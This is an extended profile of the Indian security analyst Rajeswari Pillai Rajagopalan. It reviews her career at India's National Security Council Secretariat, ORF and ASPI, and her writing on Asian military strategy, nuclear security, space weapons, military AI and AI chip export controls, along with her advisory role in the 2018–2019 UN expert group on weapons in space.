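# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan: career, writing and advisory work

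## What posts has Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan held, from university to today?

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, often called Raji, is an Indian security analyst who writes about space security, protecting nuclear material and the military balance in Asia. She is a resident senior fellow in Canberra at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which researches defence and security. Until 2024 she worked at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a policy research institute in New Delhi, where she rose over about seventeen years to direct the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology (CSST). Before that, she was an official in the secretariat of India's National Security Council. She has written, co-written or edited more than a dozen books, by ASPI's count. She has also written a weekly column for the magazine *The Diplomat* and advised a United Nations expert group on weapons in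 space.

Space security means protecting satellites, and the services on the ground that depend on them, from deliberate harm. It also covers the worry that some state will one day put weapons in orbit that can strike the Earth. States build anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons to destroy or disable satellites. Such a weapon may be a missile launched from the ground or another spacecraft that steers up to its target. Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft, sabotage and terrorism. Specialists distinguish it from nuclear safety, which is about accidents. Asian military strategy is a broader subject that covers what forces China, India, Japan and their neighbours build, how they intend to use them, and how each government interprets the others' preparations.

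### Education and government service

Her first degree was a BA in political science and government from the Sri Sathya Sai Institute of Higher Learning, according to *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, an entry on The Org, a website that compiles organisation charts. The Org is a weak source, since the entry lists her ORF directorship as a current title at the top but gives her ASPI post in the paragraph below. Her doctorate, in international relations from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, is better documented. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan (CH)*, an author profile in Chinese, dates it to 1999. Neither profile gives her thesis subject, but The Org labels the degree "International Relations/American Studies", which hints at work on the United States, though she has since written mostly about Asia.

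She described the start of her career in *Raji Rajagopalan*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview for a series on influential women in India. She entered security studies at about the time of India's 1998 nuclear tests, when interest in the field was growing. Nobody in her family had followed a purely academic career, and many of her friends' families were steering them into medicine or engineering, but her parents let her choose. After an MPhil, a research degree that Indian students commonly took before the doctorate, she joined the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, which India's defence ministry funds. She was a research officer there and has described herself as a junior scholar at the time. None of her profiles gives a starting date, but if she went there straight from the MPhil, she may well have finished her doctorate while on the staff.

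The National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS) then offered her a job, and she was an assistant director there from 2003 to 2007. The NSCS prepares analysis and papers for India's National Security Council, where the prime minister and senior ministers consider defence, foreign and internal security questions together. An assistant director in an Indian government office normally ranks below the deputy directors and directors, so this was a working-level post.

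ASPI and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists both list the post but don't describe her work there. In her interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, she explained only that she took it to see from the inside how a government frames its security policy. These sources therefore don't establish that she had a hand in any particular Indian policy of those years. The post did let her see the system at work, which gives some weight to her complaint later in the same interview that Indian officials and outside experts talk to each other too little and that attempts to make the bureaucracy less insular have not changed much.

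Accounts of the length of her stay differ a little. Rupa Publications' *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, an author page at an Indian publishing house, gives four years, while she herself said nearly five. Her version would fit if she arrived early in 2003 and left in mid-2007, and The Org lists her as starting at ORF in July 2007. Several other profiles mention "a five-year stint", but the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) member page *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, the Secure World Foundation's *Dr. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* and ChinaFile's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* share whole sentences with each other and with the ASPI profile. They therefore amount to a single statement, presumably one that she supplied.

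### The Observer Research Foundation

She left government because, she said, her interests were still academic, and ORF was a natural place to go. It has offices in Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai, an American arm and, according to The Org, between 201 and 500 staff. ORF's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) says the foundation aims to support Indian policymaking and bring Indian views to audiences abroad, through research it describes as non-partisan and independent. Its researchers work in centres and programmes that include economy and growth, strategic studies, neighbourhood studies and the CSST.

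The order of her titles at ORF is clear, but the dates are approximate. She was a senior fellow when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists profiled her, between the publication of *Clashing Titans* (2012), then her latest book, and her next book in 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* adds that she headed ORF's Nuclear and Space Policy Initiative. Judging by ChinaFile, she still held both titles after she began writing for *The Diplomat* in 2018. The Secure World Foundation, an organisation concerned with the sustainable use of space, lists her as a distinguished fellow during the UN expert group of 2018–2019, so she was probably promoted in one of those two years. The earliest firmly dated use of the new title is in 9DASHLINE's *In Brief* (2020), an interview of 24 August 2020, when she still headed the Initiative.

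She then became director of the CSST. She already held that title when she spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations, in a conversation where she mentioned the 2021 American withdrawal from Afghanistan. She remained director until she left for Australia, so she led the centre for at most four years.

The periodical *Space Alert* is a good sample of ORF's space work from Rajagopalan's years as head of the Initiative. It was in its seventh volume by July 2019, so it must have begun around 2013. That month's issue has two essays by outside writers, a digest of space news and a reading list that includes four articles by Rajagopalan. One essay is about astrobiology and proposes Ladakh and the Lonar crater in Maharashtra as training grounds for Mars exploration. The other, *Pink dragons in orbit* (Porras, 2019), is in Rajagopalan's own field and examines why diplomats make so little progress on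 weapons in space. Porras, then at the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that governments fear different things. Western states worry mainly about threats to satellites, such as missiles, jamming and hostile spacecraft, while China, Russia and many others worry about threats from space, above all American missile interceptors in orbit, which most technical experts think make little sense. He suggested that Washington give up this idea and promise to keep missiles out of orbit in return for real limits on anti-satellite weapons. He conceded that China and Russia might be stalling rather than afraid.

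The CSST's list of publications, ORF's *Issue Briefs*, covers cyber security, biotechnology, data protection, quantum computing and financial technology as well as nuclear and space policy. Rajagopalan wrote or co-wrote nine of the 34 issue briefs (short policy papers) and ten of the 16 longer occasional papers on the list, along with many commentaries. Her subjects include India's relations with China and Australia, submarines, nuclear forces and satellite launches. Some of this work predates her directorship. One paper, written long before she ran the centre, gives an Indian view of the code of conduct for space that the European Union was promoting in the early 2010s.

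Her longer papers deal with a few practical questions. On nuclear issues, she wrote about radiological security in India and, with her colleague Pulkit Mohan, about the physical protection of Indian nuclear sites and the country's readiness for a crisis. Her military studies cover roads and other infrastructure along the border with China, Chinese exercises in Tibet and the build-up of forces in the Indian Ocean. Her space papers cover India's military presence in orbit, the case for an Indian aerospace command and the ownership of resources in space. With Abhijnan Rej, she also reported on a simulation of space crises among several powers, which is useful because real cases are scarce.

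ORF is known at least as much for its conferences as for its papers. The forums it lists include the Raisina Dialogue, its large foreign policy meeting in New Delhi; CyFy, a forum on technology; and the Kalpana Chawla Annual Space Policy Dialogue, named after the Indian-born astronaut. The clearest evidence of Rajagopalan's part in this work is the CyFy journal, *Digital Debates*. ORF credits the 2021 issue to her and Trisha Ray, and the 2022 issue to the two of them and Mohan. She also edited two collections on technology and future warfare, the second with Sameer Patil, for a series that ORF runs with the journal *Global Policy*.

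### Visiting posts and teaching

In 2012 she was a visiting professor at the Graduate Institute of International Politics of National Chung Hsing University in Taichung, Taiwan. ASPI and ChinaFile both give the year, but they use the same wording and so count as one source. The World Economic Forum lists the post without a date. The Org omits it and lists a fellowship at a different Taiwanese university, National Chengchi, which no other source mentions. The Org may have confused the two universities, so the fellowship is best left out of her record unless Chengchi confirms it.

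Her other visiting post was at the Perth USAsia Centre, an institute at the University of Western Australia. The centre's own *Fellows Alumni* lists her among its 2020 fellows, and ASPI gives the months as April to December. The fellowship was non-resident, so she kept her job in New Delhi throughout. She also spoke in Perth at the centre's Japan Symposium, held with the Japanese consulate-general in Western Australia. Her published profiles list no appointment in Japan.

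In India she has lectured to officers and diplomats at the armed services' staff college in Wellington, the National Defence College in New Delhi, the Army War College in Mhow and the Foreign Service Institute, according to the World Economic Forum. These were lectures, not appointments, but few civilian researchers, and even fewer women, have taught the people who will run Indian defence policy. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that she had very few female role models when she started and that men, mostly older, still dominate the field. She told 9DASHLINE that conference organisers still tend to choose men for their panels even when established women work on the subject.

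### The Australian Strategic Policy Institute

Rajagopalan almost certainly joined ASPI in 2024, plausibly in August, the date given by The Org. ASPI's own profile confirms the post but gives no date. Other evidence fits: ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, credits her as a staff member with a book chapter published in December 2024, and her column in *The Diplomat* ended in 2024. Some profiles are out of date. The World Economic Forum's, for example, still lists her as a senior fellow at ORF, although she has since changed title twice and employer once.

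Her new employer, ASPI, has closer ties to government than her old one. The Australian Government set it up in 2001 and wholly owns it as a company limited by guarantee. The defence minister appoints its council, which must include a nominee of the leader of the opposition. The Department of Defence remains a crucial source of funding, though other government agencies, companies and foreign governments also pay for work. In June 2025 ASPI had 66 staff, 50 of them in Canberra. Its charter requires it to offer the government alternative advice on defence and strategy, inform public debate, and train people in strategic policy.

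In 2024 Peter Varghese, a former head of Australia's foreign ministry, reviewed public funding for strategic research and recommended that think tanks such as ASPI compete for grants from 2027 instead of receiving operating money directly. He also recommended placing a Defence Department observer on ASPI's council. ASPI's executive director, Justin Bassi, attacked the changes in the press as a threat to the institute's independence, but ASPI officially says it is working with the minister to carry them out. Competitive grants could make project funding more important for Rajagopalan, who researches India and space, and one of her main ASPI publications already depended on such funding.

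Her first year's work included the book chapter on how India's space policy has changed, in the *Routledge Handbook of Space Policy*, and an essay in the 2025 yearbook of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies. On 16 June 2025 she and her colleague Linus Cohen published *Mapping India–Pakistan military power*, about five weeks after a brief conflict between the two countries. She also continued to write commentary, arguing on the website Open Forum in July 2025 that Australia's attempts to stabilise relations with China, like those of other countries, had made little difference to China's behaviour.

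The project publication, *Space logistics* (Rajagopalan, 2025), is a September 2025 report on spacecraft that repair satellites, supply space stations and clear away debris. These jobs all depend on rendezvous and proximity operations, in which one craft approaches another and manoeuvres around it. A slight error in navigation or thrust can cause a collision, and the resulting debris can cause more. But her larger concern is political. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also interfere with one, and an earlier generation of anti-satellite weapons included craft with much the same abilities. A government that sees a foreign spacecraft approach its satellite has to guess the operator's intention.

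No internationally agreed rules cover such approaches. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barely addresses threats other than weapons of mass destruction, and even debris, a simpler problem, has only non-binding international rules. The UN has endorsed a guideline that owners should bring a satellite down within 25 years of the end of its mission, while the American communications regulator requires them to do so within five. Rajagopalan wants governments and companies to settle norms for close approaches before a serious accident, since after one they might go from no rules to a complete clampdown. Talks among all states have produced little, so she looks to smaller groups such as the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). A norm among these four might set a pattern, but the suspicion she describes is mainly between them and China or Russia, which are not members.

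The report grew out of a closed roundtable that ASPI held in Adelaide on 17 July 2025 with Space Machines Company, a satellite-servicing firm. The two worked together under an Australian–Indian project that the Australian Space Agency supports, and people at the company commented on her draft. Such a firm has an interest in rules that make its work look legitimate, though two outside reviewers also read the text and ASPI says it controls its own editorial judgements.

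Before her move to ASPI, she wrote a report on critical technologies for ORF in New Delhi with Danielle Cave and Jocelinn Kang, who have both also written for ASPI. The two institutes have continued to work together. They ran a joint task force in October 2024 and held an Australian edition of the Raisina Dialogue that November. ASPI's record of these events does not name the staff behind them, so her role is unclear, but few people are likely to know both institutes as well as she does.

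## What do her books and columns argue, and what do they say about AI?

Most of Rajagopalan's writing is about governments that arm themselves because they do not trust one another. She thinks the weapons deepen the distrust and that treaties rarely help because the major powers cannot agree on them. She has applied this view to armies and navies, nuclear weapons, satellites and, more briefly, AI. The main exception is her work on nuclear security, where the threat is a terrorist or a dishonest employee and she mostly recommends better administration.

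According to ChinaFile, she wrote four books alone: *Uncertain Eagle* and *The Dragon's Fire* (both 2009), *Clashing Titans* (2012) and *Nuclear Security in India* (2015). She co-wrote or edited the rest. Her profiles give totals from nine to more than a dozen, partly because she kept publishing and partly because they count differently. ChinaFile counts the 2016 second edition of *Nuclear Security in India* as a separate book. Policy Forum lists ten books, including *Locating India within the Global Non-Proliferation Architecture* (2016). ASPI's total of "more than a dozen" includes the two *Global Policy* special issues on future warfare, in which other people wrote most of the essays.

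### Asian military strategy

Rajagopalan's two 2009 books are *Uncertain Eagle*, about American military strategy in Asia, and *The Dragon's Fire*, about Chinese strategy and its effects on the region. In *Clashing Titans* (2012), she examined both countries alongside Russia and Japan and asked whether the growth of their forces might lead them to fight each other. Each of the four has a chapter on the threats its government sees, its strategy and the forces it is building. India has no chapter, but she considers throughout the book what the four countries' choices mean for it.

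She argues that as Asian states grow richer, they buy weapons to make themselves secure, which makes their neighbours feel less secure. China's military modernisation puts pressure on India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. When India improves its own forces in response, Pakistan responds to India. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can make a region more dangerous even if nobody wants a war. In a blurb for the book, Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that few people had surveyed the forces of all the major Asian powers together.

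In the chapter on the United States, she credited American alliances and forces stationed in Asia with helping to keep the peace there. But she thought the American lead was starting to erode, partly because of the DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile designed to hit ships. If China deploys it in large numbers, sending American aircraft carriers near the Chinese coast becomes riskier, and Washington can respond less quickly when an ally needs help. Kanwal (2013), a retired Indian brigadier, agreed with this analysis in the newspaper review *Enter, the Dragon* and called the book "meticulously researched".

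Kanwal was less convinced by her list of dangers to India. She feared that China might make new territorial claims, that Washington and Beijing might jointly run Asian affairs as a "G-2", and that Russia and China might draw closer at India's expense. Kanwal dismissed the G-2 as an early blunder of the Obama administration and thought a Russian–Chinese partnership unlikely and of little consequence. He saw the unsettled border with China as the central danger, and wanted India to move from dissuading an attack to deterring one, so that it would not repeat its defeat of 1962. Later events have supported her concern about Russia, which has relied heavily on China since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and his about the border, where Indian and Chinese soldiers fought and died in 2020.

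A second reviewer, the retired Indian admiral Menon (2013), questioned the book's theory in *Internal Dynamics of the Eastern Bloc*. He found "an unusual assumption" central to the book, that armed forces grow partly under their own momentum, outside the control of any grand strategy. He compared this with the German fleet before 1914, which on his account drove the rivalry with Britain without any economic or diplomatic cause. Few historians would go that far, since trade and colonies also divided the two countries. But if he is right about momentum, settling disputes between governments may do less to slow an arms build-up than it would if those disputes were the cause, and governments would have to limit the weapons directly. The publisher's description is closer to the view that governments arm for strategic reasons, since it presents the build-up as something states choose in order to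 be safe.

### Nuclear security in India

In *Nuclear Security in India*, Rajagopalan asked how well India protects its nuclear and radioactive material, and what it could learn from Britain, France and Japan. She considered the threat of a commando raid on a nuclear site, which became easier to imagine after gunmen from a Pakistan-based group staged a similar attack on Mumbai in November 2008. She also considered sabotage by staff, an attack from the air and a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. She thought cyber attacks might prove as serious as a physical assault. She considered a terrorist nuclear attack a remote possibility, but thought the consequences would be too severe to ignore.

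Her evidence came mostly from interviews and visits. Her team worked with a police university in Jodhpur and India's disaster management authority. They spoke to nuclear officials, police forces, fire services and hospitals, and visited the Kakrapar power station in Gujarat. They also interviewed officials and researchers in the three comparison countries. Some of the most useful findings are about priorities. For instance, agencies in Andhra Pradesh knew of the nuclear threat but were busy with Maoist insurgents.

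Rajagopalan concluded that India's measures were "fairly robust" and comparable to the best elsewhere. She singled out the personnel reliability programme, under which nuclear sites run extensive background checks on employees and contractors, and defence in depth, a series of barriers that slow an intruder and give guards time to react. Japan had not adopted the same vetting because of privacy concerns. Although French officials worked closely with India on nuclear safety, they did not know that India vetted staff this way. She took this as a sign that Indian secrecy was doing harm, because foreigners assumed that a country that would not describe its security had poor security.

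This put her at odds with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit whose index of nuclear security ranked India low. She objected that the index scored several dozen countries on quantitative markers and could not be expected to be accurate about each one, while her team had looked closely at one country and talked to the people in charge. The objection is partly fair, because a checklist can miss good practice that nobody has written down. But her method also has a weakness, because the officials who told her how well the system worked were responsible for it and controlled what she could visit.

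Her 20 recommendations are harder on India than her conclusion. She asked for:

- a regulator independent of the nuclear establishment, to avoid "even the appearance of a conflict of interest";
- a police force that guards only nuclear sites, like Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary, in place of a central force with many other duties;
- full background checks on temporary labourers, who went through only a normal police check;
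- a ban on smartphones inside nuclear establishments, and software made specially for them;
- more exercises in which all the security agencies take part together.

Some of her proposals came from particular cases. In 2010 radioactive material from Delhi University reached a scrapyard in the city's Mayapuri area. The university had not reported holding the material or followed the rules for disposing of it, so Rajagopalan wanted stricter accounting by universities and hospitals. At Kakrapar she noticed that the plant and the staff housing were in different administrative districts, which would slow the response to an emergency. ORF's own account of the launch, *Former PM Envoy launches "Nuclear Security in India" report* (2015), presented her proposals as a way to close remaining gaps. The lack of an independent regulator is a significant gap, and an index can reasonably count a formal arrangement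 of that kind.

The record of incidents also complicates her favourable verdict. The Sunday Times' *India's nuke materials are vulnerable to theft* described two uranium smuggling cases from 2008. In one, the son of an employee at a government minerals agency had helped a gang to move uranium into Bangladesh. The uranium in the other was low-grade and could not have made a nuclear bomb. In 2009 a reactor employee deliberately poisoned dozens of colleagues with a radioactive isotope, and an internal government report found that he had exploited numerous gaps in plant security. The poisoning counts more against her verdict, because the personnel reliability programme is meant to catch insiders like him. The Belfer Center's *India's Nuclear Security* answers such criticism by citing the ORF study and repeating its objection to "checking boxes", so it provides little independent support for her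 view.

She has returned to the subject several times. ORF published an enlarged edition of her book, *Nuclear Security In India 2* (2016), and described the original as one of the first comprehensive examinations of Indian policy. The idea of a separate guard force still has support. The Stimson Center's *Rethinking Nuclear Security* argues for an elite nuclear force and cites her book. In August 2024, about the time she left for Australia, ORF published *In Pursuit of Nuclear Security* by Rajagopalan, Patil and colleagues (2024), on how India can reduce its exposure to nuclear terrorism.

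### Edited books on space and nuclear policy

Most of her other books are collections on questions governments were debating at the time. *Awaiting Launch* (2014) gathered views on the European Union's draft code of conduct for space, and a 2015 volume dealt with the framework agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. *Global Nuclear Security: Moving Beyond the NSS* (2018) discussed what should follow the Nuclear Security Summits, the meetings of national leaders that President Obama began in 2010 and that ended in 2016.

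Rajagopalan and Narayan Prasad edited *Space India 2.0: Commerce, Policy, Security and Governance Perspectives* (2017), which several profiles wrongly list as *Space Policy 2.0*. As its subtitle suggests, the book treats space as a business as well as a security problem, which was timely because the state had long dominated India's space programme. *Military Ambitions and Competition in Space* (2021) is about the role of alliances in military competition in space.

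### The column in *The Diplomat*

Rajagopalan wrote more than 300 pieces in her six years as a weekly columnist, judging by The Diplomat's archive of her work, which has 27 pages with about a dozen pieces on each. Most take a recent event, such as a ministerial visit, a military exercise or a new set of rules, and explain what it means for the balance between China and its neighbours.

On 9 December 2022, Indian and Chinese soldiers clashed near Tawang, in the eastern Himalayas. In a column four days later, Rajagopalan attributed the clash to the lack of clarity about where the border runs. Without an agreed line, each army may patrol ground that the other considers its own. On 28 December, after Beijing had declared itself ready to improve relations, she wrote that the gap between what China says and what it does would make India and others less inclined to believe it.

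Agreed maps and patrol rules should reduce the trouble if its cause is an unclear border, but maps will not help much if the cause is Chinese policy, because Beijing could keep the border unclear on purpose. Rajagopalan used both explanations, but she has based her advice to governments mainly on the second.

Her columns treat the Quad as India's response to tension with China. In a column of 5 December on the naval exercise Malabar and other joint training, she expected this tension to lead India to expand its military contacts with the other three members. The next month she noted that some Quad members were also forming new defence arrangements with countries outside the group. She had some criticism of the Quad too, and a September 2024 piece on APLN's list of her commentary urged its leaders to "renew relevance". *Clashing Titans* gives reason to think that Beijing may see the exercises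 as a threat and build up its forces further, which would leave India with more partners but also a stronger opponent.

A weekly column leaves little time for new research, and many of hers rely on official statements and press reports. They are valuable more as a running record than as new research, since few writers in English followed India's defence diplomacy so regularly over those six years.

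### Journals, newspapers and commentary from Canberra

Her research articles have appeared in *India Review*, *Strategic Analysis*, the *International Journal of Nuclear Law* and two US Air Force journals, *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and *Air and Space Power Journal*. ChinaFile also lists the *CLAWS Journal*, from an Indian Army think tank. It puts the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, the *Journal of Peace Research* and *Contemporary South Asia* under "other writings", so her contributions there were probably shorter pieces such as book reviews. She has also written for *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Times of India*, the *Hindustan Times*, *The Economic Times* and *The Pioneer*.

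Since her move to ASPI she has addressed Australian policy more directly. In July 2025 she criticised Australia's China policy in *The problem with 'stabilising' China relations*, published in The Strategist. She argued that Japan, India and the Biden administration had tried a similar approach and gained slightly better trade access, while China continued to press its claims in the South China Sea and intimidate Taiwan. She was milder in The Strategist's *Albanese's China visit*, a collection of short comments by ASPI analysts on Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's trip that month. She called the trip an important step towards the government's goal of stable relations, and asked the government to be clear-eyed about how China's behaviour affects Australia's security. The two pieces are compatible only if stable relations are worth having for their own sake. Supporters of the policy might add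 that it is meant to prevent accidents and protect trade, and that it was never realistic to judge it by whether China's ambitions changed.

### Military AI and the export of AI chips

Rajagopalan has written about AI as a military technology and as one that governments try to keep from their rivals. She has published nothing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Military AI is a small part of her work. Of the roughly seventy articles and appearances that APLN lists between June 2022 and November 2024, one has AI in its title.

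Her fullest treatment is in *Future Warfare and Technology* (Rajagopalan, 2022), the first of the two special issues. She edited 18 essays for it, wrote the introduction and co-wrote the last essay with her ORF colleagues Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan. The three considered cyber weapons, AI, nuclear weapons and space together, and asked why governments had failed to agree on rules for them.

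On AI, the essay concentrates on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. It presents arguments for and against them without choosing a side. Critics raise three objections from the laws of war. Such a weapon may fail to tell soldiers from civilians. It may cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It also may not comply with international law, which states have a duty to check for any new weapon. Supporters expect autonomous weapons to save soldiers' lives, and argue that a machine without emotions may do less unintended harm. They also suggest using these weapons where few civilians are present, such as in war at sea.

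Leekha, Mohan and Rajagopalan were more definite about why regulation had stalled, blaming rivalry between the major powers. A UN expert group had worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and adopted guiding principles in 2019, which critics called vague. Some states wanted a binding treaty and others opposed one, while compromise proposals drew complaints from both camps. The three proposed smaller steps that need less trust: hotlines between military offices, exchanges of information, technical standards, and a larger role for companies and non-governmental organisations. Rajagopalan gives much the same advice on space. It is practical, but hotlines and exchanges also depend on governments that want to use them, and the essay doesn't explain why rivals who reject a treaty would use them well.

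They also warned about the combination of new technologies and nuclear weapons. A state that fears a surprise attack on its warning or command systems may decide to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, before any warhead has landed. A state with a small arsenal may build more weapons so that some would survive. Both responses make a mistaken nuclear war more likely or more destructive. They named AI among the causes, but their examples involve cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. They did not explain how AI itself would raise the risk, for example by giving commanders a false warning.

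Other contributors went further into AI than she did. In the 2022 collection, Ravindra Singh Panwar, a retired Indian general, examined human control over autonomous weapons and the case for global regulation. The second collection, *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies* by Rajagopalan and Patil (2024), has essays by Amoha Basrur on military uses of generative AI, by Michael Depp on AI and ground forces, and by Laura Bruun on how AI could make it harder to tell an accident from a war crime. Zachary Kallenborn warned that one machine's error may spread through a swarm of drones, so that if one mistakes a school bus for a tank, others may attack it too. In her own chapter, Rajagopalan described a vast expansion of China's nuclear forces in numbers and quality, aimed mainly at the United States but also affecting China's neighbours. In their joint introduction, she and Patil noted that several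 countries were trying to deploy autonomous weapons as quickly as possible despite growing calls for a ban.

Her column *AI Chips for China Face Additional US Restrictions* (The Diplomat, 2024) covers the supply of AI hardware. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later and again in March 2024, when it extended them to laptops containing such chips. Rajagopalan traced the policy to American officials' fear that AI would help China's armed forces plan operations, make decisions faster and jam enemy signals.

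She then reported the objections. Nvidia, the American company that once held 90 percent of China's AI chip market, warned of a permanent loss of business. Peter Wennink, head of the Dutch equipment maker ASML, said restrictions would force Chinese engineers to become more inventive. Rajagopalan granted that companies might have a point about the "economic illogic" of the controls, but predicted that political interests would prevail as long as the rivalry lasted. She was too quick to treat Wennink's argument as a business complaint. If the controls push China to build a strong chip industry of its own, they may fail as security policy too. Her column includes some evidence for this, namely Chinese subsidies for new chip factories and an official plan to replace American processors in government computers.

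Her prediction held for the rest of the Biden presidency. In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need and which Chinese firms had been buying in massive volumes, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In 2025, however, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China, although the rivalry had not eased.

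## What has she advised the UN and governments on, and what came of it?

Rajagopalan's most prominent advisory work was for a UN group that tried and failed to agree on the elements of a treaty against weapons in space. She was in Geneva with the group in March 2019 when India destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Since then she has advised governments to start with something less than a treaty, although India officially still wants one.

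### The UN expert group on weapons in space

"Prevention of an arms race in outer space" (PAROS) has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva since 1982, but by 2019 the Conference had gone nearly twenty years without agreeing on a programme of work. In December 2017 the UN General Assembly asked a smaller body, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), to recommend elements of a legally binding agreement, including a ban on placing weapons in orbit. Twenty-five states took part, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. According to its official report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on further practical measures* (2019), the group met for two weeks in August 2018 and two in March 2019, and operated by consensus.

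Rajagopalan's profiles list her as the group's technical adviser. The UN report lists her and Daniel Porras as consultants from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), though she kept her post at ORF. She did not represent India, whose expert was Vipul, a diplomat then serving as consul general in Dubai. She could advise the experts, but only they could approve or block a report.

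UNIDIR helped the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, circulate a grid in which experts entered proposals for each part of a possible treaty. Its researchers also briefed the group, and in January 2019 the institute ran a workshop for delegations, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It is unclear how much of this Rajagopalan did herself.

The chair's interim report of January 2019 describes the discussion. One expert ranked the threats to satellites by severity, from jamming and cyber attacks through lasers, hostile spacecraft and ground-launched missiles to nuclear explosions. The experts thought a treaty should cover attacks within space, from space to the ground and from the ground into space. They were less sure what it should prohibit. Some wanted above all to ban weapons in orbit, but inspectors would struggle to tell which satellites the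 ban covered because repair craft can double as weapons. Others preferred to ban harmful acts, such as deliberately creating long-lasting debris. Proposals for checking compliance included inspections before launch and "keep out" zones around satellites.

The group considered several drafts of a final report but agreed on none. Rajagopalan later blamed this partly on states that thought an effective treaty was impossible for now and wanted voluntary measures instead. Porras recounts in *Creeping towards an arms race in outer space* that the African states released the draft in April 2019 and that the General Assembly later asked the Conference on Disarmament to take it into account.

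Later UN groups have done somewhat better. In December 2020 the General Assembly asked governments which threats worried them most, and more than 30 replied, according to Scientific American's *It’s Time for a Global Ban on Destructive Antisatellite Testing*. A working group open to all states followed in 2022 and 2023, but it too ended without an agreed report. In 2023 the UN Disarmament Commission agreed on recommendations for openness and confidence-building in space. In 2024 a second expert group on PAROS adopted a report by consensus, though it discussed possible elements of a treaty without drafting one.

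The General Assembly has since created another working group, due to run until 2028. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* describes a July session of UN space talks as more constructive than earlier ones. But states still had much the same disagreements that Rajagopalan's group had faced, over which capabilities to regulate, how to verify limits and where to start.

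### India's anti-satellite test

On 27 March 2019, two days before the expert group's last session ended, India destroyed a satellite about 280 kilometres up with a missile interceptor. India became the fourth country to demonstrate an anti-satellite weapon, after the United States, Russia and China. On her blog, Rajagopalan (2019) called the timing "interesting and strange", but the test itself did not surprise her. India had worked on the technology since China's first successful test in 2007, and she thought India needed a way to deter attacks on its satellites.

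She gave a second reason in The Wire's *Having Tested Its ASAT Capability, India Should Help Shape Global Space Norms*. India had not tested a nuclear weapon in the 1960s, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. She believed the three countries with proven anti-satellite weapons might likewise ban further tests and shut India out. Now that India had tested, she wanted it to drop its ambiguity and help write the rules. But any other country could use the same argument to test first and support a ban afterwards.

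The debris lasted longer than she expected. She wrote in The Wire that it could come down within weeks and months, and in a UNIDIR paper that May she wrote that it would. Indian officials were also confident. In *Statement by Ms. Rachita Bhandari*, Bhandari (2019) responded to a presentation by Porras at the UN, saying that India had chosen a low altitude so that debris would be minimal and fall quickly. Bhandari added that there had been no specific concern about the International Space Station, which orbits much higher.

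Porras reported, however, that almost a year after the test 30 per cent of the debris was still in orbit, some of it at the space station's altitude. A collision at such speed can throw fragments into elongated orbits that climb far above the point of impact, where the air is too thin to slow them quickly. Rajagopalan's forecast was about right for most of the debris but wrong for nearly a third. She had also written that gravity would bring the larger pieces down sooner, but debris comes down because of air resistance, which usually slows small, light fragments faster. Her broader comparison was sound, since China's 2007 test, at 865 kilometres, left some 3,000 pieces in orbits that last much longer.

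### Her UNIDIR paper on electronic and cyber attacks

*Electronic and Cyber Warfare in Outer Space*, Rajagopalan's 2019 paper for UNIDIR, dealt mainly with threats other than missiles. She argued that states were moving towards cheaper ways to interfere with satellites. She defined counter-space capabilities as military means of denying an adversary the benefits of space. This was narrower than an earlier definition, which covered "anything" with that effect and so could have included trade restrictions.

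She divided these capabilities into four types:

- **Kinetic physical** weapons destroy a satellite or ground station by impact or explosion.
- **Non-kinetic physical** weapons, such as lasers, microwaves and electromagnetic pulses, do their damage without contact.
- **Electronic** attacks interfere with radio signals. Jamming drowns a signal in noise on the same frequency, while spoofing replaces it with a false one.
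- **Cyber** attacks target data and the computers that handle it, for example through the landlines that connect a ground station to other networks.

The scheme is inconsistent about lasers. A few paragraphs later, she also includes lasers, microwaves and electromagnetic pulses under electronic warfare, and says that electronic attacks cause only temporary harm. But one of her examples is a Russian airborne laser that could permanently damage a satellite's sensors if it were powerful enough. A rule that treated all electronic attacks as reversible would therefore be too lenient on lasers. The expert who ranked threats for the UN group avoided this problem by giving directed energy its own category.

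Her examples involve a range of attackers. South Korea accused North Korea of jamming GPS signals for days at a time between 2010 and 2012, which affected many planes and ships. In 2008 hackers working through a ground station in Norway completed every step needed to command an American satellite, but did no harm. An American commission traced the attack to China. She warned that her list of electronic attacks was unverified, and that few cyber attacks on satellites had been confirmed.

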